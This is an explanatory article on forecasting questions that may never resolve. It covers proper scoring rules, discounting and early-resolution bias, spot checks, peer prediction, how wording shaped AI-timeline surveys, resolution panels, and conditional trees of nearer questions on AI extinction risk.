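# Forecasting and Eliciting Beliefs on Questions That May Never Resolve

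## Why some questions cannot be scored, and what is lost

Probabilistic forecasting means attaching a probability to a statement that nobody can yet confirm, such as a 70% chance that a given party wins the next election. Governments, companies and researchers collect such forecasts through surveys, through tournaments that rank forecasters by accuracy, and through prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Tournaments and markets depend on the answer becoming known, but many of the questions that matter to a decision are unresolvable, meaning that the answer will never become known, or not in time to reward the people who forecast it. Most methods for handling unresolvable questions try to replace something that the outcome provides in ordinary forecasting.

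### How a score rewards honesty

An ordinary question comes with written resolution criteria, which state what observation will count as a yes or a no and who decides. For "Will Republicans control the US Senate after the 2022 election?", the criteria need little more than a date and a source. Once the result is known, the organiser uses a scoring rule to turn each forecast into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (x − q)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1, or 2 in sources that double the formula. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and there is no lower limit.

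Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster's expected score is best only when they report the probability they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 0.7 expects a Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. In general, a forecaster with belief p who reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q = p, so reporting the true belief minimizes the expected penalty.

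A rule that looks just as fair can fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between x and q, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but 0.30 for reporting 1. Forecasters would learn to round their forecasts to zero or one.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply for probabilities near zero, which matters for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 in 100 chance, another gives it 1 in 1,000, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of zero would receive a logarithmic score of minus infinity. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore recommend logarithmic rules for forecasts of human extinction and similar risks.

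The proof assumes a forecaster who cares only about average winnings, but a risk-averse person has some reason to report a probability closer to the middle. The proof also covers only expected scores, so it leaves open what anyone learns from a finite number of them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes experiments that trained versions of one language model on questions drawn from resolved news events, each with a different strictly proper rule as the reward. The five rules give the same incentive in theory, yet the trained forecasters had different strengths and weaknesses.

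### Five ways to fail to resolve

In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) describes the general problem of a principal who wants information from respondents who have some of it but can report whatever they like without penalty. Lehmann sorts the cases by who can observe the truth, and when. A forecast of next quarter's demand for a product is easy to score because the principal learns the actual demand soon enough to apply a proper scoring rule. In the hard cases, the principal never learns the truth, or learns it too late for a reward to matter.

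Lehmann groups distant forecasts, the effects of policies and private experiences in one class, as things that only the respondent can observe. That description doesn't quite fit policies, since an expert does not observe the effect of a policy nobody has tried. The three also need different remedies, so it is more practical to treat them separately.

Some questions resolve too far in the future. For example, we will be able to count how many people pandemics kill over the next century, but only after nearly everyone who forecast the number has died. The organiser can look for nearer questions whose answers would change the forecast, and either arrange them in a conditional tree or use them singly as proxies. The organiser can also reward the distant forecast itself by comparing it with other forecasts.

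Counterfactual questions are about a choice that nobody made. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses the natural attempt to make such a question answerable by asking for the American death toll from COVID-19 if the government mandates masks and if it does not. Only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked against an outcome. Worse, the difference between them need not measure the effect of masks. A forecaster may expect mandates mainly in severe pandemics, and so predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, while being convinced that the mandate saves lives. Such questions need to stipulate that the policy is adopted immediately, and the forecaster's reward needs to depend on a separate panel's forecasts.

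Sometimes a forecast cannot be rewarded because the payer would not survive the event. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an employee for the probability that the firm goes bankrupt next quarter. The firm promises to pay $100 × (1 − (x − q)²) at the end of the quarter, where q is the employee's answer and x is 1 if the firm goes bankrupt and 0 if it doesn't. But a bankrupt firm pays nothing, so an employee who believes the chance is 10% expects $90 × (1 − q²). This is largest at q = 0, as it would be for any belief below 100%. A bet on global catastrophe has the same problem. In such cases the reward has to arrive before the event could, which again means comparing forecasts with each other or scoring earlier warning signs.

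Other facts are known only to the respondent, such as which side effects a patient felt in a drug trial, or whether the patient drank during it. An eyewitness to a crime is in a similar position, because no one else can go back and observe the scene. Substituting a question that resolves sooner will not help, because the truth already exists but is private. The Bayesian truth serum and related methods are meant for such cases. They reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

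Lastly, a question may use a concept that has no agreed test, such as whether a system is conscious or counts as artificial general intelligence. Lehmann's scheme does not really cover such questions, because it depends on there being a definite fact for someone to observe. Rewards are premature until the organiser has settled the wording, since two honest respondents may be answering different questions.

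### What delay costs

Someone who answers a question in 2026 about the year 2100 must wait 74 years to be paid. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 paid then is worth 100 / 1.05⁷⁴ today, or about $2.70. The forecaster's choice of report also affects only part of that $100. In the worked example, reporting 0.9 instead of an honest 0.7 raised the expected penalty by 0.04, which on a $100 scale is a loss of $4 in 2100, or about 11 cents today. Honest reporting still has the highest expected payment, but the forecaster gains almost nothing from it, or from a week of research. Lehmann therefore treats payment in the far future as a weak incentive even at low discount rates.

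A plain discount at least leaves honesty optimal, because it shrinks the score by the same factor whatever happens. If the factor depends on the outcome, the guarantee is gone. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this occurs whenever an event can settle a question early. In their example Alice leads Bob one game to nil in a best-of-three series, and the question is whether Alice will win it. She can win after the second game or after the third, while Bob can win only after the third. If a forecaster values a payment after the second game at (1 + r) times the same payment after the third, the best report under the Brier score is

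G = (p + er) / (1 + er),

where p is the true belief that Alice wins and e is the chance that she wins early. Suppose the games are even, so that p is 75% and e is 50%. A forecaster who values early payment at double the late one (r = 1) does best by reporting 83%.

Real forecasts are skewed in the same direction. Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 fixed-date questions with 798 that could come true early, all from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that awards reputation points. Among 202 active forecasters, the average forecast for events that happened 30% of the time was 32.9% when the date was fixed and 36.4% when they could come early. The gap remained after adjusting for topic and for which forecasters chose which questions. Since the data are observational, some other bias about sudden events could explain it. However, forecasts were too low on a small set of reversed questions, which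 ask whether something will *not* happen. The theory predicts this result, while a general preference for drama would not. The median horizon was only 118 days, so forecasts on longer questions may well be worse.

Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies: raising rewards for later resolution, paying everyone on one fixed date, offering no reward, and correcting the forecasts afterwards. They prefer the fixed date in most fields because it is simple. For a question about 2100, it restores the incentive to be honest, but the reward is again worth only $2.70 today.

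When a prediction market takes a long time to resolve, its prices can understate how confident traders are. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months the "No" side traded at around $0.96. A buyer stood to earn about 4.2%, but only by locking money up for most of the year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that traders could be nearly certain of "No" and still pay only this much, because they want a return for waiting. The price therefore shouldn't be read as a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

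Delay also keeps informed traders out of prediction markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a trader who thinks a $0.50 contract is worth $0.60. The expected gain is ten cents, or 20%, whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years, and over five years a diversified portfolio might have returned 50% or more. Maresca reviews earlier studies that found prices on distant events drift toward 50%. Polymarket and Kalshi now pay interest on open positions. In Maresca's simulations with language models as traders, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to a two-year horizon, though real long-horizon markets had not yet run long enough to test this.

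### Why a small chance of checking is enough

*On a Reliable Peer-Review Process* (2012) contains a short proof that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. This is why a plain discount is harmless to honesty, and it also means an organiser can score each answer with a known probability of, say, 10% and pay a flat fee otherwise. In the worked example, the expected penalties fall to a tenth of their size, and the lowest is still at 0.7. Lehmann gives the case of ten published studies whose replicability is in doubt. Honest forecasts remain the best policy for all ten as long as each has some chance of a replication.

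The chance that a forecast is checked must not depend on the forecaster's answer or on the outcome. If an organiser checks only the forecasts that look odd, people have a reason to give normal-looking forecasts instead of reporting what they believe.

Counterfactual questions can in principle use the same device. If the decision-maker chooses among policies partly at random, giving each some chance, any conditional forecast might be scored against an outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that the decision-maker must then sometimes carry out a policy that the forecasts rank as inferior, and that if the chance of this is tiny, the rewards needed to compensate for that low probability vary wildly.

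Getting people to make an effort takes more checking than getting them to report honestly. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study students who grade each other's essays while the teacher regrades a share. Careful grading is worthwhile for a student when the chance of a check, multiplied by the extra reward for care on a checked essay, at least equals the amount that would compensate the student for the extra effort. If that amount is $5 and careful grading earns $50 more on a checked essay, the teacher must check at least one essay in ten. Harsher penalties would reduce that share, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Spot Check Equivalence* that most real settings do not allow negative pay.

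Gao and colleagues also proved that paying a flat fee for unchecked essays requires no more checking than a wide class of schemes that compare students with one another. Xu and colleagues dispute how widely this result applies. They judge a scheme by the money it takes to induce a given effort, and on a related measure, earlier simulations had found some peer comparisons competitive with checking 20% of the work. In either case, random checking requires that someone can find out the true answer, for example by regrading an essay or repeating a study. Nobody can do this now for the death toll of 2100, however much they spend.

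### Four goals that a score serves together

A scored outcome helps with honesty, effort, aggregation and truth all at once, which is probably why people don't distinguish between them when they discuss substitutes. But some can easily be present without the others, for example when a panel has to estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century.

A report is honest if it matches what the panel member believes, so even a five-second guess can be honest. Effort is the work of forming a belief worth having. Lehmann notes that a self-interested respondent will skip this work if it is at all burdensome and the reward does not depend on it. Unpaid surveys can still be useful because people have other motives, such as pride and curiosity, but the organiser cannot control how hard anyone tries.

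Good aggregation gives more weight to better judgement, which is usually identified by track record. The Good Judgment Project was the tournament that identified the first superforecasters (generalists with top records in scored tournaments). A participant recalls in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes on the order of 100 resolved questions to tell consistent skill from lucky guessing. The project needed nine months to do this. A panel that answers only questions about 2100 will never produce such a record, so its organiser must rely on records from other questions and hope that skill at forecasting over months carries over to decades.

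A panel can be honest and diligent, and its answers well combined, yet still be wrong if everyone on it read the same mistaken studies. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who propose having teams predict each other, concede that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. The outcome of an ordinary question eventually exposes such an error, but nothing does so when a question can't be resolved. Rewarding people based on others' answers can at best secure honesty and effort, without ensuring that the answers are true.

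### Honesty that depends on other people

When the true answer is unavailable, an organiser can still use peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with one another. Scoring against the true answer can make honesty a person's best strategy whatever others report, but peer prediction usually does so only if the others are honest too.

Suppose Ines and Tom must each say whether a past policy's effect was "high" or "low". The two are equally likely beforehand. A day of research costs $20 worth of effort and gives the right answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, so two honest researchers agree 82% of the time. The organiser cannot learn the truth and pays each of them $100 if their answers match. Ines can expect to earn, after costs:

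| | Tom researches and reports honestly | Tom always answers "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Ines researches and reports honestly | $62 | $30 |
| Ines always answers "low" | $50 | $100 |

Tom and Ines each do best by being honest if the other is honest, so honesty by both is a truthful equilibrium. But if Tom always answers "low", Ines does best by copying him, and neither gains by changing alone. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and in this example both get a higher reward than they would by being honest. As Gao and colleagues explain, schemes that reward people only by comparing their answers with their peers' answers always have such equilibria, because if nobody else's answer depends on the evidence, no one gains by consulting it. Respondents can reach one without conspiring, as when graders all drift toward something easy to see, such as the length of an essay.

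The truthful equilibrium also depends on a common prior, the assumption that all respondents would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. This assumption lets Ines infer that if her research points to "high", Tom's probably does too. Suppose she thinks Tom starts from such a different view of the policy that he would read the same evidence as "low". Then her best answer is "low", even though she believes "high" and expects Tom to be honest.

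If the organiser can instead discover the truth and pays $100 for a correct answer, Ines earns $70 on average by doing the research and reporting honestly, and $50 by always answering "low". Neither amount depends on what Tom does, so she doesn't need to predict his behaviour. Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice regardless of how others behave. Lehmann therefore advises against peer-based rewards wherever a direct check is possible.

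## Wording the question when its terms are disputed

When respondents may read a question differently, the organiser first has to separate disagreements about what it means from disagreements about what will happen.

### Splitting a term into its readings

Suppose a law ends public funding for translation degrees once AI "has replaced human translators", and a university wants to know how likely this is by 2035. People could reasonably read "replaced" in several ways. The organiser can turn the question into answerable ones in four steps:

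1. List the readings. One way to find them is to ask a few respondents to describe a world in which the answer is only just yes.
2. Write a separate question for each reading, with its own resolution criteria.
3. Ask each respondent how likely each condition is to come true and, separately, how likely each reading is to be the right one. The answers about readings must add up to 100%, so the list needs a "none of these" if it might be incomplete.
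4. Multiply the probability of each condition by the probability of its reading, and add up the results.

With three readings, the combined forecast is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where each p is the chance that a condition comes true and each w is the chance that its reading is the right one. For the law, the right reading is the one the courts would adopt. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer as follows:

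| Reading of "replaced" | Ana: comes true | Ana: right reading | Ben: comes true | Ben: right reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translations match professional ones in blind tests | 90% | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| Machines do half of all paid translation, with no human checking | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Four in five translators' jobs have gone | 20% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| **Combined forecast** | **77%** | | **23%** | |

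Ana and Ben end up 54 points apart, although they never differ by more than 20 points on what will happen. For any two people, the gap splits exactly into a part due to meaning and a part due to facts. The part due to meaning is the difference in their weights for each reading times their average probability for its condition, summed over the readings, which gives 0.6 × 85 + 0 × 50 − 0.6 × 15 = 42 points. The part due to facts is the difference in their probabilities times their average weight, summed the same way, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 12 points. If Ana and Ben both adopted the average of their probabilities about translation, they would still be 42 points apart, so they would do better to consult a lawyer about what the question means.

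Agreement on the total can also mislead. A forecaster who gave all three conditions a 77% chance would match Ana's total whatever the weights, yet disagree with her about each one. The organiser should therefore publish the separate answers along with the total, so that readers who are sure of one reading can use the figure for that reading.

The formula assumes that the choice of reading doesn't depend on how things turn out. If courts would be more likely to adopt the jobs reading once the jobs had gone, respondents should estimate how likely each reading's condition is to be met, assuming the courts have adopted that reading. If the person who posed the question can say what they meant, the organiser should ask them instead of averaging. The weights also mean different things for different questions. For a contested scientific concept such as consciousness, they express confidence in rival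 theories, and it may never be possible to check them.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to people forecasting different things. Some forecast what AI systems can do, others when organisations will use them, and others when society will change as a result. But the review adds that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often disagree even under a single definition.

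The spread of a panel's forecasts also includes each member's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts' individual uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation. To separate disagreement about meaning from disagreement about facts, one would also need to know how each expert interpreted the questions.

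### How much wording has moved forecasts about AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times, giving different versions of the same question to random subsets. In October 2023, it asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 the same about every *occupation*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

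This gap is odd, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do any job made up of tasks. It also appeared in the 2022 round, where the dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. For the 2016 round, which had 352 respondents, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations.

However, the two versions differed in more than one word. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations first asked respondents about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked them to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may well have led them to give later dates. The random assignment shows that the differences together changed the answers, but not which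 of them did.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents were thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although both versions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues themselves make the same mistake when they describe the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment, in a report that language models mostly drafted and people checked. Evidently, explicit instructions do not always override the meaning that a phrase suggests.

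AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain fixed years, and the other half gave the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the same pattern in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The median answer was 20 years when researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, but 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

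Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Their dates record opinion in 2023 and are no longer useful as forecasts. Comparing the two forms is still useful because it shows how much opinion could appear to change without anyone having learned anything about AI.

The form of a question can even affect whether opinion seems to have changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for human-level machine performance seemed to move from 2062 to 2076. The shift was statistically significant among those given fixed years (p = 0.03) but not among those given fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). With so few people in each group, this is weak evidence that the forms differ, but it is a good reason not to report a trend based on only one of them.

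Changes in the answers to the same question seem more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for tasks moved 13 years earlier and forecasts for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Both moved in the same direction, but the wording still affected the size of the change.

The closest later repetition of the test found no such effect. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Some gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave dates for fixed probabilities. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two forms (p = 0.88). The raw answers did differ for the distant future. Researchers given fixed dates put the median chance by 2100 at 70%, while those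 given fixed probabilities named 2100 as the year when the chance would reach 90%. This may be because the version with fixed probabilities offered no way to answer "never".

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) cites this 750,000-fold difference to argue that survey designers underrate the effects of wording.

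### One definition, several, or a panel

An organiser can settle on one strict definition, ask about several in parallel, or name a panel that will decide later.

A strict definition makes forecasts comparable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* warns that forecasters all define AGI differently, and that some change their definition from one forecast to the next. This is less likely when everyone answers the same written question on Metaculus. But the written definition may not match what people wanted to know. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gives an example in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. A contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end depended on when a federal agency's website showed that the shutdown was over. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update the site until the 13th,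 so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

Asking several questions in parallel keeps more of the original concept, but it takes more of each respondent's time or leaves fewer respondents for each question. Readers may also ignore most of the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 AI Impacts survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level performance. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. Adamczewski therefore prefers to publish one headline figure that gives both wordings equal weight, which puts the 50% point at 2073. This amounts to the four-step procedure with weights of one half that no respondent chose. Perhaps hardly anyone who answered about tasks or occupations had 2073 in mind, so the separate dates should appear next to it.

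A panel is most useful when people expect to recognise something when they see it but can't yet write a test for it. The panel's vote is an observable event, so the organiser can eventually score the forecasts. The organiser can also combine a panel with a strict definition. In spring 2026, LEAP respondents forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a definition based on professional performance and cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

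But forecasting a panel's verdict is different from forecasting the event. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal (2025) gives the example of an expert who thinks rapid AI progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Anyone who took this for the expert's forecast of rapid progress would overstate it by more than half. The organiser can recover the original forecast by also asking for the 90% and the 20%, since (36 − 20) / (90 − 20) is about 23%. This correction fails if the expert thinks the panel is equally likely to call progress rapid whether or not it is, because the forecast of the verdict then doesn't depend on the expert's forecast of progress.

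A LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone who thinks a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 may answer that 100% of volcanologists will later say it erupted, because they expect the volcanologists to agree. If they thought the chance was 49%, they might answer 0%.

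The institute scores these answers by squared error, so a respondent's best answer is the average share they expect. For the volcano this would be 51%, so in principle one can recover a probability from the answer. But respondents must average over possible futures in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its report.

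Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel, because an expert who will say "rapid" no matter what can still predict fairly what colleagues will say. titotal replies that readers cannot tell from a single number whether someone doubts rapid progress or doubts the panel. Asking for the expert's own probability as well solves this, though nobody can score that answer. Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario had household robots unloading dishwashers by 2030, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

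The choice of panelists also matters. In a market worth over $200 million on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit, several news outlets described what he wore as a suit, and the first ruling was "yes". Holders of a cryptocurrency token that carries votes on such disputes then reversed it to "no". Hall points out that large holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. The rules should therefore exclude anyone with a stake, and specify the majority needed and what evidence counts. For a question that runs to 2100, the rules also have to specify who will choose the successors of today's panelists.

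Hall proposes replacing the panel with a language model, with the exact version and prompt fixed before trading begins. The model would have no money at stake, and traders could inspect the arrangement in advance. It could still misread its sources, and someone could plant stories in them. Hall made the proposal in a newsletter published by a cryptocurrency venture investor, and says that tests of such models' accuracy are still under way. For a distant question, somebody would have to keep the old model running for decades.

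### Questions that fail despite careful wording

Even professionals often write flawed questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has had to annul roughly 8% of its questions. Markets also face disputes over outcomes. In 2024 traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The organisers had to choose between official information and the consensus of credible reporting, which pointed to different winners. In another case, someone allegedly edited the online map that was to settle a contract on territory in Ukraine.

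Bosse and colleagues built a system in which language models write the questions. It produced 14,073 candidates from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other model-based agents with web access rated each candidate for quality, ambiguity and whether it could be resolved automatically. The system kept only candidates with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

Outside forecasters looked at 149 of the surviving questions, accepted about 75%, and judged 8% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An expert carefully resolved a random 100 and found three that needed to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that the failure rate is about 4%, half that of Metaculus. The sample is small, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%, and the advantage over human question writers is uncertain.

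All three failures came from missing data, not from a disputed word. In one case a government shutdown had stopped data collection, and in the other two the named source did not publish the required figures. An organiser can catch the second problem by looking up the current figure in the named source before asking anyone for a forecast.

Automated resolution tends not to annul questions that have failed. The system used three copies of one model, with a different model to break ties. The three copies would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and the tiebreaker annulled only five. They also had trouble establishing that an obscure event had not happened, since finding no news of it proves little.

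These questions all concerned current events and resolved within about three months. The filters also discarded any candidate whose terms looked open to dispute, so the low failure rate is weak evidence about questions on AGI or consciousness. An organiser could still run each reading of a disputed term through similar checks. The reading that matters most may fail them. If it does, the organiser should keep it and look for relevant questions that resolve sooner.

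## Building a conditional tree of nearer questions

A conditional tree starts from a target question that nobody can score and branches into nearer events that will resolve. Each branch ends with the forecaster's probability for the target, given which events along the branch have happened and which have not. An organiser can use the tree to decide which events to watch, and to record in advance how much each should change the forecast.

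The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, counting a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

### From an interview to a question

The researchers began by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each, about what would change their minds. Each interviewee first gave a probability for the target question. They then listed events that they thought were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and that would raise their probability a lot. They picked the best one, said what their new probability would be if it happened, and repeated this for 2050 and 2070. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose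 interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

People who expected AI to advance quickly found the dates too late, so the interviewers began letting each person choose their own dates. Interviewees also tended to name dramatic, unlikely events despite the 10% floor.

Few experts have practice in writing resolution criteria, so a separate team turned their ideas into 75 questions, though it never finished some of them. One expert suggested that small groups might be able to make a virus capable of causing extinction. The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists agree that someone could create such a pathogen within 70 years, and at least 30% agree that it would probably cost under $5 million. The writers also adjusted thresholds so that the answer wasn't obvious in advance.

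For each question, forecasters then gave the probability of the target as things stand, the probability of the nearer event, and the probability of the target if that event happens. These three figures determine the probability of the target if the event does *not* happen, though an organiser can also ask for it directly as a check. A 30% chance of the event and a 10% chance of the target if it happens imply at least a 3% chance of the target overall, so a forecaster who gives those figures cannot consistently put the target at 2%. The survey prompted people to revise inconsistent answers. Even the superforecasters often struggled at first to give consistent ones.

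### What an answer is worth

Suppose the target question is whether a pandemic started by an engineered virus will kill 100 million people by 2100. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that investigators will trace some outbreak to an engineered virus by 2035. If they do, she will put the probability of the target event at 10%, and if they don't, at 1%. Her forecast today should then be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

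A simple measure of what she would learn is the expected squared change in her forecast:

0.2 × (0.10 − 0.028)² + 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.028)² ≈ 0.0013.

This is also how much she expects the answer to reduce her Brier penalty on the target question. McCaslin and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead. Their value of information is

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)).

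Here U is the target, C is the nearer event, and P(U|C) is the probability of the target if the event happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When a forecast moves from p to r, it equals

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

In the example this is 0.058 if investigators trace an outbreak and 0.0079 if they don't, so the value of information, which is the improvement she expects in her logarithmic score, is 0.2 × 0.058 + 0.8 × 0.0079, or about 0.018.

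The raw number is hard to interpret, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most anyone could learn, which is the value of knowing the answer to the target question itself. This maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or 0.128 for a forecast of 2.8%. The outbreak question is therefore worth 14% of the maximum. Two other questions for the same forecaster come out much lower:

| Event by 2035 | Chance | Target if yes | Target if no | Expected squared change | Share of maximum VOI |
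|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators trace an outbreak to an engineered virus | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.0013 | 14% |
| Public funding for virology doubles | 50% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.000004 | 0.06% |
| A government admits to building a virus meant to kill millions | 0.1% | 50% | 2.75% | 0.0002 | 0.9% |

The funding question is the most uncertain of the three, but its answer would barely change her forecast on the target question. A confession would change that forecast enormously, but she is almost sure it won't come, and she would learn almost nothing from its absence. This is why dramatic suggestions from interviewees usually make poor questions.

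### Joining the best questions

Two questions that score well separately may largely duplicate each other. Suppose the forecaster also considers whether investigators will trace an outbreak to an engineered virus between 2036 and 2045. She thinks this is 50% likely if there has already been one by 2035, and 10% likely if there hasn't. Her tree has four branches:

| Outbreak by 2035 | Outbreak in 2036–2045 | Chance of this branch | Target |
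|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 16% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 4% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 5.5% |
| No | No | 72% | 0.5% |

Multiplying the target's probability in each branch by the chance of that branch and adding the results gives 2.8% again, as it must. Knowing only about the earlier outbreak is worth 14% of the maximum, and knowing only about the later one is worth 16%. Knowing about both is worth 21%, less than the sum of 30%, because the earlier outbreak makes the later one more likely.

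To build a tree of this kind, the institute asked its superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four high-scoring questions, and seven answered. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. It rose about elevenfold if all four events happened and fell by roughly two-thirds if none did. A simplified version used only two events: the panel verdict on extinction-level viruses, and an AI system unintentionally killing over a million people with no effective response. The superforecasters put the chance of both at 2.8%, and both happening would raise their average probability of extinction to 6.2%.

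Even the starting probability in this tree was unstable. The average had been 0.25% some months earlier. Most of the rise came from one person, who went from 1% to 4.2%. A second person went from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the other five did not change their estimates.

### Nine times as informative

The method takes a lot of work, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better questions than those already available. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with 10 popular questions about AI from Metaculus and the play-money prediction market Manifold. Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1%, judged the questions. Among those resolving by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically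 significant (p = .10).

The top question, on a million unintended deaths and a failed response, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The second, on whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things such as voting, travel or their own bank accounts, scored 3.6%. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of controlling superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. The score for whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess rounded to 0.00%.

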